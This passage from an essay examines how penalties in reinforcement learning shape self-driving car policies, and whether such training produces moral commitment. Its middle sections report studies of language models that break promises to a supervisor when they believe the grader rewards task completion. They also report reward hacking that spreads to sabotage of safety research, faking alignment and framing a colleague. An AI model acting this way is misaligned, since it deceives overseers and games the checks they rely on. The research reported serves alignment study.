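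A week after the British draft appeared, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and must monitor their vehicles on the road. Because these requirements apply to the finished vehicle and its manufacturer, a company could in principle meet them with a badly designed reward function, provided that the car drove well.

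European ethics guidance deals more directly with how to distribute risk. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) advised the European Commission on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Its 20 recommendations include a group on road safety, risk and dilemmas, according to Robohub's summary, *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021). Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had issued more specific rules in 2017, which put human life above damage to animals or property. In unavoidable accidents, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or offsetting one victim against another, but they allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The rule putting human life above other damage looks like a strict priority, which a weighted sum represents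 poorly.

### Asking people: the Ethical Decision Head

Designers can also ask people which outcomes they prefer and fit the reward to the answers. Mbrice and colleagues did this for the Ethical Decision Head, their module for crashes that braking can't prevent. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario consists of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each possible path.

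Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, looked at pairs of simulated outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A neural network called a reward model then learned to give each outcome a score, *r*, that predicts these choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

By default, 70 per cent of the agent's reward came from this score and 30 per cent from a fixed reward for basic safety.

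Mbrice and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from a rulebook, not against the raters' choices. The utilitarian label is whichever action hits the fewest pedestrians. This label excludes passengers, though the scenarios record their number and utilitarians normally count everybody. The Kantian label is always to hold course.

Mbrice and colleagues intended the optional −100 penalty, which is off by default, to stop the car from deliberately using a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere. However, the penalty applies to any swerve that hits somebody. Suppose the car swerves to avoid five people and hits a sixth in the next lane. It is penalised, but it hasn't used the sixth person as a means, because the swerve would have worked just as well if the lane had been empty. A car that holds its course so that a pedestrian's body will slow it down before it reaches a cliff does use the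 pedestrian as a means, but it receives no penalty because it didn't swerve.

With human feedback, the agent matched the utilitarian label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained on the environment's own reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a test score and the second is the highest point on a training curve.

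Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent learned human ethics faithfully. They say the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and the agent adopted that preference. Noise in the raters' preferences could explain the results at least as well. Swerving left is the utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the agent trained with feedback never did it. A reluctance to redirect harm doesn't by itself explain why the agent avoided swerving left but still swerved right. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, which means that it learned accidental features of a small sample. This could produce a lopsided policy that neither rater wanted. Counting how often the raters favoured each action would help to decide between the explanations.

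Even if the agent did learn the raters' preference, two people can't tell us much about anybody else. Suppose both favoured self-sacrifice. Even if only 22 per cent of the population did, two people picked at random would both favour it about one time in twenty. Collecting more answers from the same pair would tell us more only about those two people. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding is about this pair, although they write in the abstract that the method learns ethics "as humans live it".

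A larger survey would solve that problem, but the designers would still have to choose whom to ask, what to ask and how much weight to give the answers.

### Recording the reasons

Readers cannot tell from the number alone whether a penalty expresses a judgement about injury, helps the agent learn, or summarises what two people preferred. Lambert and colleagues propose that designers record this background in a Reward Report, which describes the system, explains what it optimises and why, and sets out how it may affect different people. The report also includes technical details, test results, a maintenance plan and a log of later changes. Lambert and colleagues wrote example reports for a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical driving policy for merging traffic.

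They want designers to keep the report up to date after release, because a system can change its surroundings in ways the reward doesn't cover. For instance, if most cars on a road minimise their own travel time, they may crowd out the remaining human drivers. Knox and colleagues also recommend writing down the intended reward function separately from any extra rewards that help the agent learn, which would make any such report easier to check.

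Documenting a penalty doesn't correct a badly chosen value, but a log written during tuning makes it harder for the designer to invent a respectable reason afterwards. The designer with the stationary car might have written, "Collision penalty cut from 100 to 10 because the car would not move." An auditor would then know not to treat the 10 as her judgement of how bad an injury is, and could ask whether she ever raised the penalty again.

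## What training on a penalty puts into the policy

Researchers have to study the policy itself to establish how a penalty changed it, even if a log records why the designer chose that penalty. The effect depends heavily on the situations the agent trained in and on what its network could already do when training began.

### One update, step by step

Policy-gradient algorithms make actions that turned out well more likely and actions that turned out badly less likely. Suppose the car at the crossing has the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number, θ. When it comes to the parked van, it brakes with probability

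$$b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

and otherwise holds its speed. At the start θ is 0, so the car brakes half the time. After each drive the algorithm updates θ, using a small step size η:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(g-\bar g)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here *g* is the return from this drive and *ḡ* is the average return, so the bracket is positive when the drive returns more than average and negative when it returns less. The derivative gives the direction to move θ to make the action the car just took more likely. At the start it is 0.5 for braking and −0.5 for holding speed. Beside the van, braking returns 9 and holding speed returns 4.6 on average, so *ḡ* is 6.8. With a step size of 0.01, there are three possible updates.

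| What happens | Return | Difference from average | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes | 9 | +2.2 | +0.011 |
| It holds speed and nobody steps out | 10 | +3.2 | −0.016 |
| It holds speed and hits a pedestrian | −44 | −50.8 | +0.254 |

The collision penalty's only effect is to raise the chance of braking from 50 to 56 per cent. The penalty enters the calculation once, as part of the return, and after the update only the new value of θ remains.

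At the open kerb, where the chance of a collision is one in a hundred, the same procedure teaches the car to hold speed, even though every collision makes braking more likely. The car has a second number for this situation, which also starts at 0. One collision moves it 0.266 towards braking, but the 99 safe passes that accompany each collision together move it 0.381 the other way.

A real policy has thousands or millions of parameters, and the algorithm calculates a derivative for each. The same parameters determine how the car responds to vans, kerbs and people, so training on a crash in one place also changes what the car does elsewhere. The algorithm also doesn't identify which action caused the crash. If the car changed lanes two seconds earlier, training makes that lane change less likely too, until training on other drives where changing lanes there was harmless corrects this.

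In EthicAR, the penalty affects the policy less directly. The algorithm trains separate networks, called critics, to predict the reward and the ethical cost that will follow an action. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted ethical cost. The policy is still model-free, meaning that it selects actions without predicting their consequences. Once training ends, it can drive without the reward function or the critics.

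### Two cars with the same score

Suppose a simulated town always has someone on every marked crossing and never has anyone elsewhere in the road. Two cars train there. Car A's network responds to people in the road, while car B's responds to the painted stripes. They brake at the same moments and receive the same reward on every drive, so nothing calculated from their rewards can distinguish them. Multiplying the collision penalty by a million wouldn't change this, because neither car ever incurs it.

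Then both cars meet a pedestrian in the middle of the road, between two crossings. Car A brakes and car B doesn't.

Training can produce either of the two policies, depending on factors the reward function doesn't determine, such as the network's structure and starting parameters. Stripes are large, bright and always the same shape, so a network may well learn to detect them before it learns to detect people.

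Adding a few mid-road pedestrians to the town may not be enough. If they appear in one drive in 10,000, car B loses 53 points on that drive, the difference between braking (9) and a collision (−44). Averaged over all drives, that is about 0.005 points, and training may well stop before it corrects a shortfall that small. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that training that gets close to the highest expected return can still produce a policy with the wrong goal, if the situations that would distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough.

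In this version of the town, a larger penalty helps. Making it a hundred times as large raises car B's average loss to about 0.45 points per drive. The 2025 work instead recommends training the agent to minimise its regret, the gap between its return and the best return possible in the same situation. The algorithm searches for the situation where regret is greatest and trains the agent to reduce it there. Car B's regret in front of the mid-road pedestrian is 53 points, no matter how rarely that pedestrian appears. This method still requires a simulator that can put a pedestrian in the middle of the road, so someone must have anticipated that situation.

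### Experiments on goals

Car B is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. In the most famous experiment on the problem, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

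Under their definition, a policy misgeneralises if assuming it has a goal explains its behaviour better than assuming it has none, and if it also earns low reward by the intended measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally specified how low the reward has to be. The missing threshold hardly matters when an agent misses a coin, but setting one for a car would mean deciding how many times it may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

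More recently, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its target, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents had one target throughout, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different target. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

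The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, even though nothing in training had rewarded them for doing so. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, although the reward had always depended on both.

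Agents also remained attracted to features of the first target after the second stage, even when those features were no longer related to the reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents relied on it more heavily and learned less about what was new in the second target. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the result considerably.

This could matter for driving because designers sometimes teach a car to drive before they introduce the full collision penalty. A car that already relies on the stripes might learn less about people than one that was trained with the penalty from the start. Brown and Young's mazes are too simple to establish this, but they show that the final reward function doesn't determine what a policy has learned.

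### Risk to others in the EthicAR tests

The tests of EthicAR show that a policy's safety record may reveal little about what the policy responds to. Li and Okhrin trained agents on the selfish and ethical costs, and also trained a "standard" agent on the reward function alone. That function includes the collision penalties, so even the standard agent lost more points for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a car.

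The standard agent, LSTMSAC, has no cost limit and receives any selfish or ethical cost as an ordinary penalty. It imposed an average risk of 0.398 on others, at least four times as much as either version of EthicAR under the strictest cost limit, 0.6. Because LSTMSAC and EthicAR are different agents, the table separates the effect of the objective from that of the algorithm. The number after each ± in the table is the spread.

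| Agent | Standard | Selfish | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | – | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
| EthicAR without extra replay of rare events | – | 0.154 ± 0.128 | 0.165 ± 0.135 |
| SACLag (no memory of earlier steps) | – | 0.158 ± 0.131 | 0.213 ± 0.193 |
| LSTMSAC (cost as a penalty) | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.158 ± 0.135 |

Adding either the ethical or the selfish cost to LSTMSAC reduced the risk to others by about 60 per cent, with almost no difference between the two. For SACLag, training on the ethical cost led to more risk for others than training on the selfish cost. Li and Okhrin also tested limits of 0.75 and 1. Across all three limits, the ethical version of EthicAR was always safer for others than the selfish one, but for the two stripped-down agents, the selfish version was safer for others in five of six comparisons.

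Under the strictest limit, the selfish version of EthicAR also put other people at less risk than any of the three comparison agents trained on the ethical cost. If low risk to others were taken as a measure of concern for them, an agent trained only to protect itself would rank above three trained to protect everyone.

Even for EthicAR, the spreads of the selfish and ethical versions overlap heavily. The averages may still differ reliably, but someone watching a single drive would have little chance of telling which cost function the car was trained on.

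Li and Okhrin interpret the results more favourably. They say the selfish version did well because a car that chooses smooth, safe paths for itself also creates fewer hazards for others. They take the cases where the ethical cost did worse as a sign of ineffective training, which is plausible because those agents also failed to keep reliably within their limits. They also say that concern for others benefits the car itself. The ethical version faced less risk than the selfish one at the two stricter limits (0.029 against 0.041 at the strictest), but slightly more at the loosest.

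Their explanation of the selfish version's record is probably right. In most traffic, the same manoeuvre protects both you and other people, so the record can't reveal concern for others. In one test scene, EthicAR and another car both needed to turn left across each other's path. Every agent gave way, though the standard one came within 0.4 seconds of a collision.

A more informative test would use scenes in which the two aims conflict, such as one where a car can avoid a lorry only by moving towards a cyclist. If the ethical penalty changed what the policy responds to, the ethical and selfish versions should behave differently in such scenes.

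### Is avoiding the penalty the agent's goal?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training an agent with penalties does not generally give it the goal of avoiding penalties. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but it has no reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened a tendency to deal with rubbish, never one to seek button presses.

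One objection is that training selects for agents that collect reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, training that selects for collecting reward also selects for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but humans did not end up caring mainly about that.

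Turner also concludes that reward doesn't express how good outcomes are, since its function is to shape the network. This goes too far, because a reward function can still rank outcomes, whatever the algorithm does with the numbers. But the argument does establish that the trained policy need not rank outcomes the same way.

A second objection relies on theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for instance, keeps an estimated value for every state in a table and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects the values everywhere. Turner remarks that if people learned this way, they would be forced to cross the world for cocaine. But learning algorithms with such guarantees generally have to keep trying every action in every state, and a real agent that did so would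 soon destroy itself.

That reply is weaker for a simulated car, which can crash as often as its designers like. But a simulator contains only the situations its designers provided, and convergence guarantees for a table of values don't automatically extend to a neural network. In the town with no mid-road pedestrians, car B already has the highest possible return, so even perfect convergence wouldn't turn it into car A.

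Agents that plan pose a more serious difficulty. A planning car predicts where each manoeuvre would lead, uses a learned value function to estimate the return from there, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate, so an estimate of the penalty affects every decision on the road. In a comment on the essay, Jacob Cannell argued that an agent able to predict how future rewards will change it can also predict the rewards themselves, and will pursue them. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

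A car that plans can still make car B's mistake. If its value function was trained in the simulated town, it may assign a low value to driving over an occupied crossing but an ordinary value to driving at a person between crossings. The car would be maximising estimated reward, but the estimate would be wrong in the same situations where car B's policy is wrong.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, raised a further objection in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour a policy that pursues reward. This applies only if reward sometimes differs from task success during training and the system is capable enough to detect the difference. EthicAR's policy receives positions and speeds, and has no information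 about how Li and Okhrin scored it, but a large language model may have a great deal of information about how it is scored.

Turner has since accepted part of this. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent knew what a reward was. He now says he overlooked that language models have already read about rewards when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. He considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. He also still rejects the idea that reward is an agent's goal by definition.

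### Models that know about graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models act on what they believe about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Observing ordinary behaviour isn't enough to tell, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to get a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

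The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

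They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

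The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, preferences attributed to the grader also gained influence during training, while the relative influence of users, the company's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

These results come close to what Turner doubted. When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late version usually kept its promise even when that meant doing worse on the task. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. They also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions. So the experiment shows that the model's beliefs about reward affect its behaviour, but not that reward is its final goal.

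Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

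A penalty for harm could therefore produce a language model that avoids harm only where it predicts a penalty from the grader. If the grader catches every harmful act in training, that model and one that avoids harm everywhere would score the same, as cars A and B did.

### When narrow training changes wider conduct

Language models also differ from driving policies in that they have learned from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together, so training that targets one kind can change others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which code written for a user contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

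One explanation is that the network already contains something like a malicious character, which the flawed code strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with public parameters. It identifies a small set of directions in the network's internal activity that exist before the harmful training and are common to four unrelated kinds of bad example. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

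Betley's models learned by imitating examples, but reward can have a similar effect. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models trained on programming tasks whose tests they could cheat. The models learned to reward hack, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

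Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. One way to cheat was to end the program before any test could run. After training, they measured misconduct as the average of ten scores. In one of the misconduct tests, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

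Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, and only in the runs where they did. The five cheating runs ended with average misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward function rewarded passing the tests and contained nothing about colleagues or blackmail. The other misconduct came from what the model already associated with cheating.

### The same act with permission

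Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for insecure examples for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Those models showed almost no broad misalignment on the standard questions. What the models learned therefore depended on what the code suggested about its writer, as well as on the code.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove the instruction afterwards. In one demonstration, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training instruction was to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

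Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of examples that otherwise caused it. One set contained only unpopular tastes in art and music. Instructions that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction describing the behaviour makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

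Jose and Stastny found that this also works with reward. They told some models during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models learned to cheat too, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward function and the behaviour it rewarded were the same with and without this framing, so the framing alone changed what the models did in situations that training never covered.

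The form of the permission matters, however. Before other models learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained them on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. These models spoke well of reward hacking when asked, but after they learned to cheat, their misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit even from permission in the prompt, so the method may not work for every model.

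Permission can also make the problem harder to find without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined the models trained on code for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but the figure was 25 per cent when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches a model an invented word for settings where bad behaviour is expected. Just mentioning "quarantine" in the prompt raised the model's misalignment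 score from 0.21 to 0.51.

The effect may be weaker in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Afterwards, similar or opposite instructions caused no misalignment, but repeating the exact instruction still caused it in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training answers.

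Good conduct might spread in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) proposes rewarding beneficial traits directly, in the hope that they carry over to tasks outside training. If this works, a penalty for one kind of harm could also make a language model less likely to cause other kinds, if it has learned to associate them. EthicAR's policy has no such associations. Its network began as random numbers and has only processed traffic, so a penalty for hitting cyclists can't make it less likely to deceive another driver, unless the two behaviours happen to occur together in traffic.

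## When an aversion to harm counts as a moral commitment

Training with a penalty for harm can make a self-driving car safer, and it can change how a language model behaves in tasks that training never covered. Neither effect shows that the agent has a moral commitment. A moral commitment is a stable disposition to give weight to a consideration because of what makes it matter, even in situations where no penalty was ever applied. People who call an agent moral often mean something less demanding.

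### Four standards

An agent meets the standard of *conformity* if it does what morality requires in the situations it actually meets, and of *robust conformity* if it would still do so when its incentives or surroundings changed. *Guidance by harm* requires the agent to represent that somebody would be hurt, and to act as it does because of that representation. *Guidance by reasons* requires the agent also to be sensitive to what makes the hurt matter, such as the fact that a person would suffer it and hasn't agreed to it. An agent has a moral commitment if its guidance by reasons lasts.

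These standards give different results in four cases. The first is a simple automatic brake, which divides the distance to the nearest obstacle by the closing speed and stops the car when the result falls below one second. The second is Kant's shopkeeper, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges a child the same price as everybody else, but only because honesty is good for business. The third is the selfish car, the version of EthicAR that counts only the risk to itself. The fourth is the policy that always stays in its lane.

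| Case | Conformity | Robust conformity | Guidance by harm | Guidance by reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake | Usually | Against bribes, but not against fog | No | No |
| Shopkeeper | Yes | No | No | No |
| Selfish car | Usually | No | Harm to itself, at most | No |
| Always stays in lane | Sometimes | No | No | No |

The shopkeeper understands far more than the brake, but the brake is in one way more robust, because incentives can't change what it does. The shopkeeper would overcharge a tourist he expected never to see again. He may know exactly how a cheated child would feel, but this knowledge has no effect on his prices. The selfish car resembles him, because protecting itself usually protects other people too, just as honesty is usually profitable for him.

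The policy that stays in its lane follows the rule "never swerve" whatever the incentives or surroundings, but it drives into people it could have steered around. Robustness is therefore valuable only if the agent conforms to the right standard.

An agent can meet a more demanding standard and still fail an easier one. A tired driver who cares about pedestrians may still hit one that the automatic brake would have avoided. The standards are ranked by what they require of an agent's motives, not by how well it avoids harm.

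An agent can also respond to harm without responding fully to the moral reasons against it. A getaway driver may steer round pedestrians to avoid hurting them, but only because an injury would bring more police. Even a car that minimises injury as an end in itself can overlook some of these reasons. A passenger in labour might ask it to go faster over the speed bumps and accept the bruises. If the car gives her bruises the same weight whether or not she agreed to them, it ignores how her consent affects their moral importance.

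An agent can have a moral commitment without having a moral theory. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes helping him right. In principle, a machine might also respond to what makes an action right, even if it couldn't explain its conduct.

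### The case for moral credit

The best argument for crediting a trained agent with a moral aversion starts from a theory of desire:

1. To be averse to something for its own sake is for one's learning system to treat it as a punishment.
2. Somebody who avoids hurting people because of such an aversion deserves moral credit.
3. People acquire at least part of their aversion to harm through reward and punishment.
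4. Training on a penalty for harm gives an agent a learning system that treats harm as a punishment.
5. So the trained agent has an aversion of the kind that earns people moral credit.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder set out the theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that a reward here means whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. The brain compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and the difference changes how it values things in future. If a smile from a dancing partner produces a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, Juan wanted the smile, or something it signifies, such as approval. Aversions work the same way through a parallel system for punishment.

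Schroeder's theory has an advantage over the more common view that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn imagined a man, whom Pober calls Radioman, who turns on every radio he encounters. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The common view implies that he wants the radios on, which seems wrong. Schroeder's theory doesn't imply this, nor does it imply that an automatic brake is averse to harm just because it prevents collisions.

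On Arpaly and Schroeder's account of moral worth, a right action deserves praise to the extent that it comes from an intrinsic desire for what is in fact right or good. The shopkeeper wants to deal honestly only as a means to profit, so he gets no credit. Huck does get credit, because he wants to help Jim for Jim's sake.

### Learned aversions in people

The premise about human learning draws on a psychology paper, Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), which distinguishes two ways of valuing actions. A model-based learner predicts an action's outcome and values that outcome. A model-free learner stores a value for the action itself, based on how similar actions turned out before. If pushing other children has usually led to tears and a telling-off, a model-free learner gives pushing a negative value and avoids it without predicting what would happen.

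In one of the experiments Cushman describes, people performed pretend harmful actions, such as shooting somebody with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of aversion. The effect was weaker when they watched someone else do the same or made similar harmless movements. They knew that nobody would be hurt, and if they had only been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them as much as acting.

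Such aversions also seem to influence moral judgement. Researchers asked people how upset they would be to perform harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who expected to be more upset were also more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. Distress at seeing people hurt predicted these judgements weakly at best.

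Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, gives a similar account and adds a third influence, a reflex that suppresses action when something bad is expected. Young children learn from experience that hitting brings punishment and signs of distress, and adults also tell them that hitting is forbidden. Crockett suggests that both kinds of lesson attach negative value to the action.

Later experiments support part of this. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, asked people to choose between pictures that could lead to painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. Each first choice usually led to a particular second pair of pictures, but on about 30 per cent of trials it led to a different pair. If one of these unusual trials ended in a shock, a model-based learner would tend to repeat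 the first choice, because it would probably lead to its usual pair next time, while a model-free learner would switch to the other picture.

The 36 people in the analysis used both methods, but relied more on the model-free one when the shocks were for the stranger. On a scale where 1 is entirely model-based, they averaged 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves.

This result concerns how people who already want to avoid harm learn to do so. Lockwood and colleagues told the participants whom the shocks were for, so nobody had to learn from punishment that a stranger's pain was bad. The results also vary between tasks. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026) reports a task in which 92 adults earned money for themselves and for an anonymous future participant. The adults planned less when earning for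 the other person, but the gap was smaller among those who generally gave more weight to other people's interests. If anything, this links concern for others with thinking about outcomes.

In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) objects that people have many learned aversions to actions they don't consider wrong. Someone who once got ill after eating oysters may find them repulsive without disapproving of people who eat them. Ayars also finds little evidence for a central prediction of the model-free account, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements when all else is equal. Learned aversion may contribute to human morality, but an aversion needs something more to count as moral.

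### Does the penalty belong to the agent?

A person's reward system is part of the brain, but in the standard set-up for machines the reward function is outside the agent. One might therefore conclude that the penalty belongs to Li and Okhrin, and that EthicAR has no aversion of its own.

Where the penalty is computed doesn't settle this, though. If a man's pain signals came from a device on his belt, he would still be in pain. We could likewise count the reward function, the learning algorithm and the policy as a single system, which does treat harm as a punishment. But that system exists only during training, and only the policy is later used to drive the car.

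*Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that a reward in the ordinary sense is something a person has earned or consciously worked for. A reward in reinforcement learning doesn't have to be either. Schroeder's argument moves from this technical sense to the ordinary one, in which a reward is something the person wants. Without that step, we can't infer anything about desire from the fact that an algorithm uses a reward.

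An aversion can also belong to an agent in the sense that the agent can revise it. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that a reinforcement learner can't revise its aversions. Suppose its reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may pick grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will pick cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Similarly, an agent with a bad reward function can choose good over bad only by accident or out of ignorance, and can't learn to prefer good. Sripada concludes that it isn't morally responsible for the bad things it does.

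Sripada considers several repairs. Adding randomness makes the agent less predictable but gives it no more control over its aims. A higher-order reward function could choose among ordinary ones, but somebody has to set the higher-order one in advance. A designer could also reward doing "whatever morality requires" and let the agent work out what that is. But another designer could just as easily reward "whatever your selfish interests require", and that agent could act only by mistake on any moral principle it discovered.

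As Sripada acknowledges, the argument doesn't distinguish machines from people. If humans are also reinforcement learners, which is an open empirical question, then we aren't responsible either. The argument is also only about responsibility, and leaves open whether the agent cares about harm. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, a kind person deserves credit for kindness even if they didn't choose to be kind.

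### Does the aversion survive training?

The premise about machine training has a more serious problem. According to the reward theory, to have a lasting desire is to have a learning system organised so that thinking of the desired thing would help produce a reward signal. Sleeping parents still want their children to be safe because their brains are still organised this way.

Once deployed, EthicAR no longer has that organisation, because the policy drives without the ethical cost or the critics. By the theory's definition, the deployed car has no aversion to harm, even if the training system had one.

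Under Pober's revision of the theory, a different kind of car might count as having desires. The revision identifies desires with the brain's predictions of reward, whereas Schroeder's version identifies them with the brain's response to reward received. A planning car that keeps its learned value function still predicts how rewarding each manoeuvre would be, so it is a better candidate for having desires than EthicAR. But in Pober's account the predictions are part of a system that learns from its errors, and a deployed car's value function usually no longer changes.

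A defender of machine aversions could instead deny that caring requires learning. Suppose an illness destroyed a nurse's ability to learn from reward, but she still hurried to patients in pain and grieved when they died. It would be strange to say that she had stopped caring. This is a good objection to the reward theory, but it doesn't save the argument for machines. That argument relied on the learning system to get from penalty to aversion. If caring doesn't depend on the learning system, we need other evidence that the car cares.

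### Does the origin of an aversion settle its content?

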